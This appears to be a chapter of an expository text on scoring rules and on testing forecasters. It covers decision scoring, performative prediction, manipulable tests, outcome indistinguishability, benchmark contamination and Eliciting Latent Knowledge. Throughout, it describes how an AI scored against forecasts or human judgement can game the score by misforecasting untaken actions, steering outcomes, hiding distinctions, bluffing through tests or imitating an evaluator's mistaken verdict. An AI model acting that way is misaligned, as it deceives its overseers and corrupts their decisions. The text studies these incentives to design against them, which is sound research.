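Another repair is to leave the decision partly to chance. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved that a strictly proper rule exists if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. For example, the owner could take the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, then divide each score by the chance of the action that produced it, as with the guard's uneven checks. The AI's expected score is then the sum of the expected scores for A and B, whichever action it favours. Honest forecasts give 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67, and reporting 0.05 for A lowers the total to 1.37. Randomness without the division is not enough, because the lie would still raise the expected score from about 0.76 to about 0.91.

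Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, proved that markets of forecasters need this randomness. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the decision maker is certain not to take, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ. The result for a single forecaster is slightly weaker. A strictly proper rule can let some forecasts rule out an action, but there are always forecasts arbitrarily close to these that rule out none.

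The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse according to the forecasts. In the ransom case this lowers the chance of recovering the diamond by only half a percentage point. But a hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a drug that it expects to be lethal, and a forecaster who doubts that the hospital would give the drug has no reason to be honest about it. Taking such actions less often brings back the problem with rare checks, because a system that learns from its scores would seldom be scored on its forecasts about them.

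### Paying for results

An owner who is unwilling to gamble can ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay a share of the proceeds. Othman and Sandholm's rule already works this way. An AI that forecasts p in effect buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share is worth 1 if the diamond comes back. If it forecasts 0.6 for A, it pays 0.36 for 1.2 shares and expects them to bring in 0.72.

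Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every rule that makes an honest recommendation optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Such a rule can strictly reward honesty about only one number describing the recommended action's outcome, its expected value to the decision maker. When the only outcomes are success and failure, that number determines the probability of success, but with more outcomes most of the forecast goes unrewarded. Rewarding accuracy about the rest would again give the expert a reason to recommend a worse action. In one of the paper's examples, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. A version of the Brier score gives an expert who forecasts honestly a score of 1 for recommending the bad action and only 1/m for recommending the best one.

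Shares also require the owner to put a value on every outcome, and they pay according to what the owner can observe. An AI with a share in "the camera shows the diamond" is paid whenever the diamond appears on camera, whether or not it is really there.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, wanted a symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, so that nobody has to value them in advance. No such rule is even quasi-strictly proper for a single forecaster when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson's solution is to score two or more predictors against each other. With two, each receives its own score minus its rival's. If q is the true probability of success for the action taken, predictor 1 expects

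(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which made B attractive, appears in both scores and cancels.

Suppose the owner takes whichever action has the most favourable forecast from either predictor. If both predictors report 0.05 for A, the owner takes B and both have an expected score of zero. But either one could switch to an honest 0.6. The owner would then take A, and the honest predictor would gain 0.55² = 0.30 from its rival on average. A predictor that exaggerates by reporting 0.9 for B makes the owner take B, but loses 0.64 on average to an honest rival. In equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own report, both report 0.6 for A and the owner takes A.

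The forecasts for B are much less constrained. In this example, any pair of forecasts for B below 0.6 is also an equilibrium, so the owner learns that B is worse than A but not how much worse. The owner can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among the acceptable ones. This is safer than randomising over all actions, because the owner never has to risk a disastrous one. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can be quasi-strictly proper, so ordinary training for accuracy is unlikely to produce this incentive by accident.

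The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and their results can fail when one does not. Hudson proves a similar result for two predictors when the owner averages their forecasts. Suppose both know that A's chance is 0.6, but only predictor 1 knows that B's is 0.1, while predictor 2 believes it is 0.5. If both are honest, the owner takes A and predictor 1 expects to gain nothing. Predictor 1 can do better by steering the owner to B, where its rival is badly informed. If it reports 0 for A and 0.11 for B, the averages are 0.30 and 0.305, so the owner takes B and predictor 1 expects to gain 0.16.

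Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained against a second set of predictions from the same network kept improving on both measures. The method still worked in some runs where Hudson made the two sets differ slightly by switching off random parts of the network, though this difference in information is much milder than in the example above.

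### Forecasts that alter the event

A forecast can also change the event it predicts even when nobody is using it to choose between listed actions. If an AI announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and failure becomes more likely. This is usually called performative prediction. A market that settles on its own participants' reports is an extreme case, because the event they are predicting consists of those reports.

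Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected score is 0.76. If the forecaster reports 1, the chance of failure rises to 0.8. The forecaster loses 0.04 because its report is 0.2 too high, but the outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to 0.80, the highest any report can achieve. For a second bank, whose chance of failing is 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 0.4 and the best report is 0, which lowers the chance to 0.2. The scoring rule therefore rewards the forecaster for making the first bank more likely to fail and for falsely reporting that the second is safe.

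*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule fully avoids this problem, because for every such rule there are cases like these where the only fixed point is not the best report. If the rule is smooth enough and f is drawn at random in a reasonable way, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

A model trained only on past events can't gain from influencing outcomes during training, because its forecasts come too late to change them. Hudson lists several ways this behaviour could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep using the systems that score best. Or a model trained on history might generalise in an unwanted way once it can affect what it predicts.

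Some events have no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In their simplified model, there are many cases without distancing and few with it. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the cases and a lower one allows them, so every forecast is wrong. Boeken and colleagues treat the forecast as an intervention in a causal system, as the Scientist AI design also does, and ask for a separate forecast for each policy. In this example, forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whichever policy the government chooses.

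This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, here the policy, and no hidden cause influences both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only the causal structure, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not earn the best score. The owner of the diamond also asked for conditional forecasts, and the AI scored best by lying about A. Boeken and colleagues show that if people may respond to the forecasts in any way, the forecaster may gain by lying even about the action they end up taking. This can happen when people respond to nearly correct forecasts by choosing an action that is hard to predict.

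They propose two remedies. One rewards the forecaster for the decision maker's success and, to a smaller degree, for accuracy. If the owner knows that the two actions differ by more than 0.4 in their chance of success, the AI could receive 1 for a recovered diamond plus 0.4 times the old score. It would then receive 0.90 for honesty and 0.46 for the lie about A. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit does not apply here because it covers rules that must work for all beliefs, and the known gap excludes near ties between actions.

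The other remedy estimates how much of the penalty comes from the outcome's unpredictability and subtracts that amount. Say a hospital gives 50 patients a treatment with a forecast success rate of p, and 30 recover. The penalty is the squared difference between p and the observed recovery rate of 0.6, minus 0.6 × 0.4/49 (about 0.005). On average this equals the squared difference between p and the true probability of recovery, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital to a more predictable treatment. This method needs at least two outcomes for each treatment used, and it doesn't reward honesty about treatments that nobody receives.

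### Questions that leave the decision alone

The forecaster and the decision maker may also be the same. In a quiz, a contestant might have to give an answer and state the probability that it is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the forecast earns 3 × (1 − squared error) points. A contestant whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right, and who reports 40%, expects 0.4 + 3 × 0.76 = 2.68 points. The same contestant can get 3 points by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%. An AI that is rewarded for both its answers and its stated confidence can have the same incentive.

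*Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) examines which questions of this kind can be rewarded without giving people a reason to choose differently. The quiz question is one of them if the rewards are in the right proportion. If a right answer earns 1 point and the forecast earns at most 1 point, an honest contestant with a chance p of being right expects p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p² points, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding the forecast doesn't change the choice here because every right answer earns the same, so the probability of being right is also the expected payoff from the answer.

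More generally, one can always safely reward honest answers to a question about the expected payoff of a choice, or about that payoff plus any quantity the choice cannot affect. It is therefore safe to reward answers about expected regret, which is how far the choice is expected to fall short of the best one in hindsight. In many problems it is unsafe to reward answers about the probability that the choice will turn out to be the best, though that sounds like a more natural measure of confidence.

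Tests with several questions also produce unsafe cases. Pęski and Stewart prove that nobody can safely reward a forecast of whether one's score will exceed a cutoff. Say a student needs at least one right answer out of two to pass, and thinks the answers are "yes, yes" with probability 0.6 and "no, no" with probability 0.4. Answering "yes" twice has the highest expected score, 1.2, but only a 60% chance of passing. Answering "yes" and then "no" guarantees a score of exactly 1, so a forecast of passing is certain to be correct. A small reward for the forecast wouldn't change this student's answers, but it would change the answers of a student whose probabilities were close enough to 50–50. It is safe, however, to reward a forecast of how much one's score will improve from the first half of a test to the second.

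These limits apply to questions whose answer is a single number. An evaluator who can ask for someone's entire set of probabilities can remove the conflict by choosing at random whether to reward the decision or the probabilities. With more than a few facts, though, there are too many possible worlds to ask about.

### Letting the predictor choose the partition

Most decisions depend on only a few distinctions between outcomes, and the predictor may know better than the decision maker which ones they are. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, study how to reward a predictor for choosing the partition as well as the probabilities. In their example, a manager can keep an old software system or deploy a new one:

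| Outcome | Value to the manager | Probability with old system | Probability with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old system is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45. If the predictor reports only "success" and "failure", and the manager treats the two outcomes within each cell as equally likely, the expected values become 7.40 and 7.75, and the manager deploys the new system. The reported chances of success, 0.70 and 0.75, are accurate, but the coarse partition doesn't show that most of the new system's failures are major. If the predictor reports minor and major failures separately, the manager correctly keeps the old system. Those three cells are enough, since splitting "success" as well would not change the decision.

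Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single predictor report the simplest sufficient partition, unless the decision maker can specify in advance exactly how they would respond to every forecast. The proof uses the coarsest partition, which has one cell and conveys only that something will happen. Sometimes the decision maker needs nothing more, because no further detail would change the decision, so the rule must give the one-cell report the top score. But the report also gets the top score when it omits something important, because it is identical in both cases. The result still holds when the predictor also reports probabilities and the evaluator sees the outcome of the chosen action.

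A second predictor can resolve this deadlock. In Hudson and colleagues' "second opinion mechanism", predictor 1 proposes a partition and predictor 2 may split its cells further. Both are rewarded for simplicity, but if the split changes the decision, predictor 2 gains four points and predictor 1 loses four, which is more than simplicity can earn either of them. If predictor 1 gives the manager only "success" and "failure", predictor 2 can gain the four points by separating minor from major failures, which reverses the decision. Predictor 1 therefore does best to propose the simplest partition for which further splitting would not change the decision, and predictor 2 does best to repeat it.

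A variant lets predictor 1 reply with a further split and escape the penalty if this restores the original decision. It produces the simplest partition that leads to the decision the manager would make with full information, and this partition can be much less informative. In the software example it has only one cell, because the manager keeps the old system by default when the two systems look equal. If predictor 2 argues for the new system by separating success from failure, predictor 1 can reply by separating the two kinds of failure.

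Both predictors must have the same beliefs and know how the manager decides. The manager must be able to understand a distinction once somebody points it out. When the mechanism must also elicit probabilities, Hudson and colleagues combine it with zero-sum scoring, so the predictors again need not be honest about actions the manager doesn't take.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to reveal as few pixels as possible of a handwritten digit while still letting a second network classify it. The model learned to reveal about 35 of the 784 pixels, and the second network's accuracy stayed above 98.5%. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge which of two programs was better when Sonnet could see neither. Given a plain request, Opus proposed nearly 14 tests on average. When the researchers described one of the mechanisms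 and told Opus to act as if it were maximising its score, it proposed fewer tests and Sonnet was right more often than with the ordinary prompts. This shows that Opus can work out what the mechanism calls for, but the comparison included no second predictor, so it doesn't show that the incentives would restrain a model that wanted to hide something.

The researchers also trained eight open models on the actual rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, ended up proposing many more than it had at the start.

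## What passing a test proves about a forecaster

Suppose rainy and dry days strictly alternate, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, like the AI that put the chance of a museum loan at 0.5 every morning, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every day correctly. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that any predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated.

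This forecaster at least has to know how often it rains. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of weather without knowing even that, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The randomness is essential because, for any fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast, there is a sequence in which it rains exactly on the days when the rule gives rain less than a 50% chance, so the rule is miscalibrated on that sequence.

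### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration is only one test, and a tester might hope to find a better one. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this hope fails for a very wide class of tests. Suppose that:

- the test ends after a fixed number of days, and passes or fails the forecaster on the basis of the daily forecasts and the weather;
- a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the weather.

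Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can randomize their forecasts so that they pass at least 94.9% of the time, whatever the weather does. The same holds for any other figure below 95%.

The proof treats the test as a game between a forecaster who wants to pass and an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail. The forecaster picks a theory, meaning a complete rule for forecasting from any past weather, and the opponent picks the process that produces the weather. If the opponent has to choose first and reveal the process, the forecaster can announce the process's true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. Choosing among several processes at random doesn't help the opponent, because the mixture is itself a process with true probabilities. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that the order of choosing makes no difference in a game of this kind,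 as long as the players can randomise. So even if the forecaster has to choose first, some random mixture of theories will pass against every process with a probability of at least 95%, less an arbitrarily small margin.

Suppose a bluffer has a hundred theories, and for any sequence of weather, the test rejects at most one of them. If the bluffer picks a theory at random, the chance of failing is at most 1% on any sequence.

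The theorem proves that a suitable mixture exists but doesn't show how to find it, and for some tests the computation may be too hard in practice. The bluffer also has to know the test in advance, and no single strategy passes every test. A pass can therefore still be good evidence if the tester has reason to think the forecaster didn't prepare for that particular test, though it can't rule out a capable bluffer who did.

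A test that requires an average Brier penalty below 0.2 would fail a forecaster who always says 50%. It would also fail a true expert if a fair coin toss decided the weather, since 50% would then be the correct forecast and would incur a penalty of 0.25 every day. The theorem doesn't apply to this test, but only because the test violates the theorem's second condition. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't determine what score an expert should get.

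### Narrowing the possible processes

A tester who knows something about the weather can better distinguish an informed forecaster from a guesser. Suppose the tester knows that it rains independently each day with the same probability, either 0.9 or 0.1, and the forecaster must name one of the two at the start. After ten days, a forecaster who named 0.9 passes if it rained on at least six of them, and one who named 0.1 passes if at least six were dry. An informed forecaster passes 99.8% of the time and a guesser about half the time.

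This works because the list of possible processes leaves out their mixtures. Suppose the tester also has to allow for a process in which a coin toss at the start decides whether the chance of rain is 0.9 or 0.1. The correct forecast under that process is 0.5 on the first day, 0.82 after one rainy day and 0.89 after two. If a forecaster who reports these numbers passes 99% of the time overall, then that forecaster must pass at least 98% of the time under each of the two original processes, so a bluffer can pass by reporting the same numbers.

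Mixtures cause the same problem in larger classes. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers processes in which the probability of a sequence depends on how many rainy days it contains but not on their order. Any mixture of such processes is also in this class, so bluffers can still pass any test with a fixed number of days. With an infinite record, however, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that a true expert is certain to pass and that no bluffer can be sure of passing. It compares the long-run share of rainy days in the record with what the forecaster initially believed about that share, which can be inferred from the forecasts.

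Even an infinite record is not enough by itself to expose a bluffer. Shmaya proved in 2008 that if the outcomes could come from any process, bluffers can pass essentially every test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes.

Passing a test is also different from learning the truth. In Sandroni and Shmaya's class of processes, an uninformed forecaster who reports a (r + 1)/(n + 2) chance of rain after r rainy days out of n will eventually make nearly correct forecasts, but their test for that class can still expose the forecaster's initial ignorance. When every process is possible, no method can learn them all, but an uninformed forecaster can still pass the tests.

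### Asking about weather that never comes

A prequential test uses only the forecasts made along the way. A tester could instead demand the forecaster's whole theory on the first day, including what the forecast for Wednesday would be if Monday and Tuesday were dry. If Monday is wet, nobody will score that forecast, but the tester can still use it when deciding which sequences count against the theory.

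In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) use this freedom to build a test that a true theory passes with probability one and that no bluffer can be sure of passing. They start from a list of sequences that includes every possible beginning. For each theory, the test rejects sequences extremely close to those on the list, with closeness defined so strictly that the theory gives the rejected set a probability of zero. But the rejected sets of different theories overlap so much that a bluffer who picks among theories at random will still fail on some sequences.

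Those sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but they may still be unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed forecaster will probably fail. For any finite list of processes, a bluffer can pass with high probability under every one of them. The test also has no deadline. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if forecasters may announce any theory, no test that accepts the truth can be relied on to expose a bluffer within a given number of periods. Asking forecasters for full theories therefore helps in principle, but is of little use to a tester who needs a result by next year.

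### Comparing two forecasters

The Brier cutoff had no standard for how predictable the weather was, and a second forecaster supplies one. The natural test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and compares the two products. The logarithm of the ratio of the products is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic penalties. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, show that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, either a test of this kind identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were nearly the same. The test requires no prior knowledge of the process and can reach any desired reliability within a fixed time.

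The comparison ranks two forecasters but doesn't establish that either is right. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and another always says 10%. For each forecaster, the test multiplies together the probabilities given to what actually happened. If it rains on five of ten days, the first forecaster's product is about 135 times the second's. The test divides a total weight of 1 in proportion to these products, so the first forecaster gets 0.993 even though both are wrong.

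No test can always rank the correct forecaster first. Suppose a true expert correctly gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day, while a rival says 90% and then copies the expert from the second day on. If it rains on the first day, which happens half the time, the rival stays ahead forever. This misranking does little harm, because the rival's forecasts are perfect from the second day. A more serious problem is that two forecasters who agree on every scored event always tie, as the two predictors of the diamond did.

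### Contracts that attract people who can find out

A tester can try to offer a contract that only real experts would want to sign, instead of judging their forecasts. This fails if expertise is only having the right beliefs, because a charlatan may hold any belief that an expert holds and would then value the contract just as highly. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that it can succeed if expertise is instead knowing how to find things out.

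In a case based on their example, a treatment helps either three-quarters of patients or one-quarter. Only an expert can run a pilot study, which costs $2 and points to the right answer three-quarters of the time. Whoever signs the contract receives $15, names the less likely outcome for the next patient, and pays $32 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, expects to lose $1, and declines. An expert with the same initial beliefs can run the study, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, and expects to gain $1 after the cost of the study.

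Experts who start out more confident also find the contract worth signing, with or without the study, but so do confident charlatans. A charlatan who is sure that the treatment helps three-quarters of patients expects to gain $7. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will fail to deter charlatans with certain beliefs. The contract also shows only that someone can learn, not that they have the right answer now.

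### Matching nature for a chosen set of tests

So far, the ability to pass a test without knowing the truth has looked like a defect of the test. It can also be a goal for the predictor. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask for a predictor whose simulated outcomes nobody can tell from real ones, using a chosen set of tests. To simulate an outcome for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2, one makes the patient "ill" with probability 0.2. For every test A in the set, the predictor has to satisfy

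|P(A answers "yes" on a real case) − P(A answers "yes" on a simulated case)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. No answer counts as a pass here. A test that answers "yes" more often on simulated cases than on real ones exposes the predictor just as surely as one that does so less often.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain medical history, and three predictors give each patient a risk of falling ill:

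| Group | Patients | Fell ill | Flat predictor | History predictor | Reversed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such history | 900 | 135 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| History, smoker | 50 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| History, non-smoker | 50 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The flat predictor is calibrated overall, since 200 of the 1,000 patients fell ill. But the test "has the history and fell ill" returns "yes" for 6.5% of real cases and only 2% of simulated ones. The history predictor removes this gap. The reversed predictor also removes it, even though it has smokers and non-smokers the wrong way round, because its average for patients with the history is also 0.65.

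A test that uses the predictions as well as the outcomes can catch the reversed predictor, because only 40% of the patients with the history to whom it gave 0.90 fell ill. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many chosen groups, and Dwork and colleagues prove that it is essentially equivalent to passing all tests of this second kind for a closely related set of groups. The history predictor still passes, though 0.65 is wrong for every patient with the history. It fails only when someone adds a test that takes smoking into account. Similarly, the forecaster who says 50% every day fails once the tester looks at odd and even days separately.

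One can build a predictor that passes by starting with any predictor, finding a test that distinguishes its outcomes from real ones, adjusting the predictions in the direction given by the test, and repeating. Each adjustment brings the predictor measurably closer to nature's probabilities, so the process ends after a number of rounds that depends on ε but not on how complicated nature is. If the tests use only individual cases, with or without the predictions, the finished predictor need not be much more complex than the tests.

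A forecaster can pass a test and still be wrong. Dwork and colleagues consider a world in which half of all people are certain to fall ill and half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell which are which. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 passes every feasible test, though it is off by 0.5 for every person. Passing a set of tests rules out only the errors those tests can detect.

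Testers can run stronger tests when they have more access to the program. A medical board, for example, might query the program about invented patients or read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, there are worlds where no efficient predictor passes all the tests this access allows, even though the tests themselves are efficient. They conclude that auditors of risk predictions, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the program, because historical predictions alone permit only weaker tests.

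### When the model may have seen the test

A weather forecaster can't look up tomorrow's rain, but the answers to AI benchmark questions are often already online. AI forecasting benchmarks avoid this problem by asking about future events. For other subjects, the evaluator may have to assume that the model was trained on the test questions and their answers. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when such a test can still measure accuracy.

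In Talwar's basic model, the evaluator and the developer receive the same sample of questions with correct answers. The developer may then produce any model, and the evaluator sees only its answers to the questions in the sample. Whether these answers reveal the model's accuracy depends on how concentrated the questions are. Talwar calls a distribution of questions amenable if, for any positive tolerance, some finite set of questions covers all but that fraction of what people ask. Any distribution over a finite list of questions is amenable, so in practice the important factor is the size of that set.

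A small share of possible questions probably accounts for most of what passengers ask a transit agency's chatbot. If there are a million possible questions and the i-th most common is asked in proportion to 1/i², the hundred most common account for more than 99% of use. It doesn't matter much whether the chatbot memorised the price of a monthly pass, because passengers will ask about that price. Talwar points out that removing such questions from the test because the model may have seen them would make the test less accurate. Word use is fairly concentrated too. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 distinct words account for nearly 93% of the total.

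Sums of two random twenty-digit numbers are at the other extreme, since no manageable set covers a noticeable share of them. Suppose two models have both memorised the test sums, but one can add and the other gets every sum outside the test wrong. Their test answers are identical, so the evaluator has to give both the same accuracy estimate, which must be off by about 50 percentage points or more for at least one of them. Talwar applies this argument to any distribution to prove that the evaluator's worst error is at least half the share of questions outside the sample.

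Relying on concentration also requires a larger test. A fresh test needs roughly 1/α² questions to estimate accuracy to within α. A test that the model may have seen needs roughly k/α², where k is the number of questions that cover nearly all use. For k = 1,000 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 400,000 questions instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. The test must be this large because a developer could make the model fail on exactly the questions that are more common in real use than in the sample.

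### Extra queries and self-correction

The evaluator can do better by asking the model new questions, even without knowing the answers. The model could follow the right rule on the test and a different one everywhere else, so checking that the new answers follow some simple rule isn't enough. Talwar's solution uses self-correction, a technique from the theory of program testing, to reconstruct the answer to one question from the answers to others.

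Suppose a model must say whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones in certain positions, here the first and third, answering 1 for odd and 0 for even. The test contains the string 1011, whose correct answer is 0. The evaluator picks a random string, say 0110, and flips the digits of 1011 wherever the random string has a 1, which gives 1101. A model that follows the rule answers 1 for both 0110 and 1101. Two odd counts combine to an even one, so the reconstructed answer for 1011 is 0, which is correct.

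Neither of the two queries is the test question, and each by itself is a random string, so memorising the test doesn't help. If the model follows a different rule of the same type outside the test, its reconstructed answers will disagree with the known ones about half the time. If it follows the right rule with occasional errors, the evaluator can repeat the procedure with other random strings and take a majority vote. Apart from sampling error, the resulting estimate of the error rate is never too low and at most a constant factor too high.

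The evaluator still needs to know the rule's type in advance and have enough correct answers to single out the right rule of that type. Talwar's examples are mathematical rules of this sort, and extending them to more kinds of tasks is an open problem. The impossibility result allows for a developer who is actively trying to mislead, so it describes a worse case than ordinary models present. Talwar cites earlier work in which image classifiers did noticeably worse on fresh images than on a familiar benchmark but kept nearly the same ranking. A cruder check related to self-correction already works on language models. When researchers shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, which leaves the right answer unchanged, the models' scores fell significantly.

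## Evaluators who see only part of the situation

Talwar's evaluator had correct answers to the test questions. For many questions nobody has correct answers, so developers score the AI against somebody's judgement instead. An AI can then score well by learning to predict the evaluator's verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) tells the diamond story in more detail. An AI protects the diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out actions that lead to highly rated footage. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief and another might put a fake on the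 pedestal, yet the predicted footage could be the same.

To correctly forecast what a hacked camera will show, a predictor must represent the hacking somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. To extract it, they add a "reporter", a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can tell what happened. They hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow.

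To examine this hope, the three researchers suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

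- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point lies in the vault.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can a person check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | "there" | "there" | yes |
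| Thief takes it in plain view | "gone" | "gone" | yes |
| Thief leaves a crooked photograph | "gone" | "gone" | yes |
| Thief leaves a perfect photograph | "gone" | "there" | no |

Only the checkable cases can go into the training data, and the two reporters have identical losses on them. If a person mislabels one, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

Better labels help only up to a point. If a person operates the vault, plays a trick that onlookers miss, and then supplies the label, this would catch a reporter that imitates the onlookers but not one that checks for every trick a human could think of. That second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why explaining a fact to people should take as few resources as training a network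 to exploit it. The strongest AI might therefore always have information that its best-informed evaluators lack.

### An attempt to break the tie

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published this analysis, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly.

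A robber could hide the theft of a diamond by raising a screen that shows a film of it. Raising the screen might take one second in the first attempt and then half as long in each attempt as in the one before, until in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the footage. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator answers "gone" for the first nine and "there" for the tenth. A penalty on abrupt changes of answer would therefore seem to favour the direct translator.

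It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but these may not vary smoothly with the world. If the predictor stored its picture of the room as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its state but would describe a very different room. The direct translator's answers would then have to change sharply, and the penalty could be larger for it than for the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center tried other definitions of continuity and found none that reliably favoured the direct translator.

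### Who observes what

Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayesian networks with added variables for the AI's decisions and for its scores, which are called utilities. An arrow into a decision represents information the AI has when it decides.

In the weather example, arrows run from the three measurements to the AI's answer, and from the sunshine to the measurements it influences. The score depends on the question, the answer and the measurements. No arrow runs from the sunshine to the score, because nobody measured it. Changing the scoring formula doesn't help, since every formula available to the evaluators has the same inputs.

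An AI may know more than the people questioning it even if both have the same data. For example, a drone may send its operator a camera feed and a stream of laser distance measurements. Neither the drone nor the operator directly observes the shapes of nearby objects, but the operator can't interpret the laser data, so the drone may know much more about those shapes.

The diagrams can also represent changed conditions by assigning new probabilities to some of the variables. An "agent" is then a rule that gives a way of answering for each set of conditions, and it is robustly capable if its answers have the best possible expected score under all of them. Suppose a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, while the developers check answers about the wind against another weather station. A robustly capable agent then estimates the wind from the temperature and rainfall instead of repeating the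 gauge's reading.

### When honest answers are true

In this framework, an answer is a single value with no probability attached. It is truthful if it is the variable's actual value and, as before, honest if it is the most probable value under the AI's own model.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap between honesty and truthfulness with football referees who rely on their linesmen. One referee has linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats one of their calls that happens to be wrong. Another has perfect linesmen but believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but not truthful, the first because he lacked information and the second because he had a bad model of the world.

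Their theorem on truthfulness and honesty removes both causes. It assumes that the AI's observations always leave only one possible value for the variable in question. Above some level of capability, the AI's best guess is then always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier result that an agent that scores close to the best possible under a wide enough range of conditions must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. A sufficiently accurate model gives the true value a probability above one half, which makes that value the AI's best guess.

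Richens and Everitt's result covers almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the conditions and the answer affects only the score. Forecasts that cause bank runs are therefore outside the theorem. The requirement about observations is also hard to meet, because an AI that sees only the footage of the diamond cannot rule out that the camera is filming a perfect photograph, however capable the AI is.

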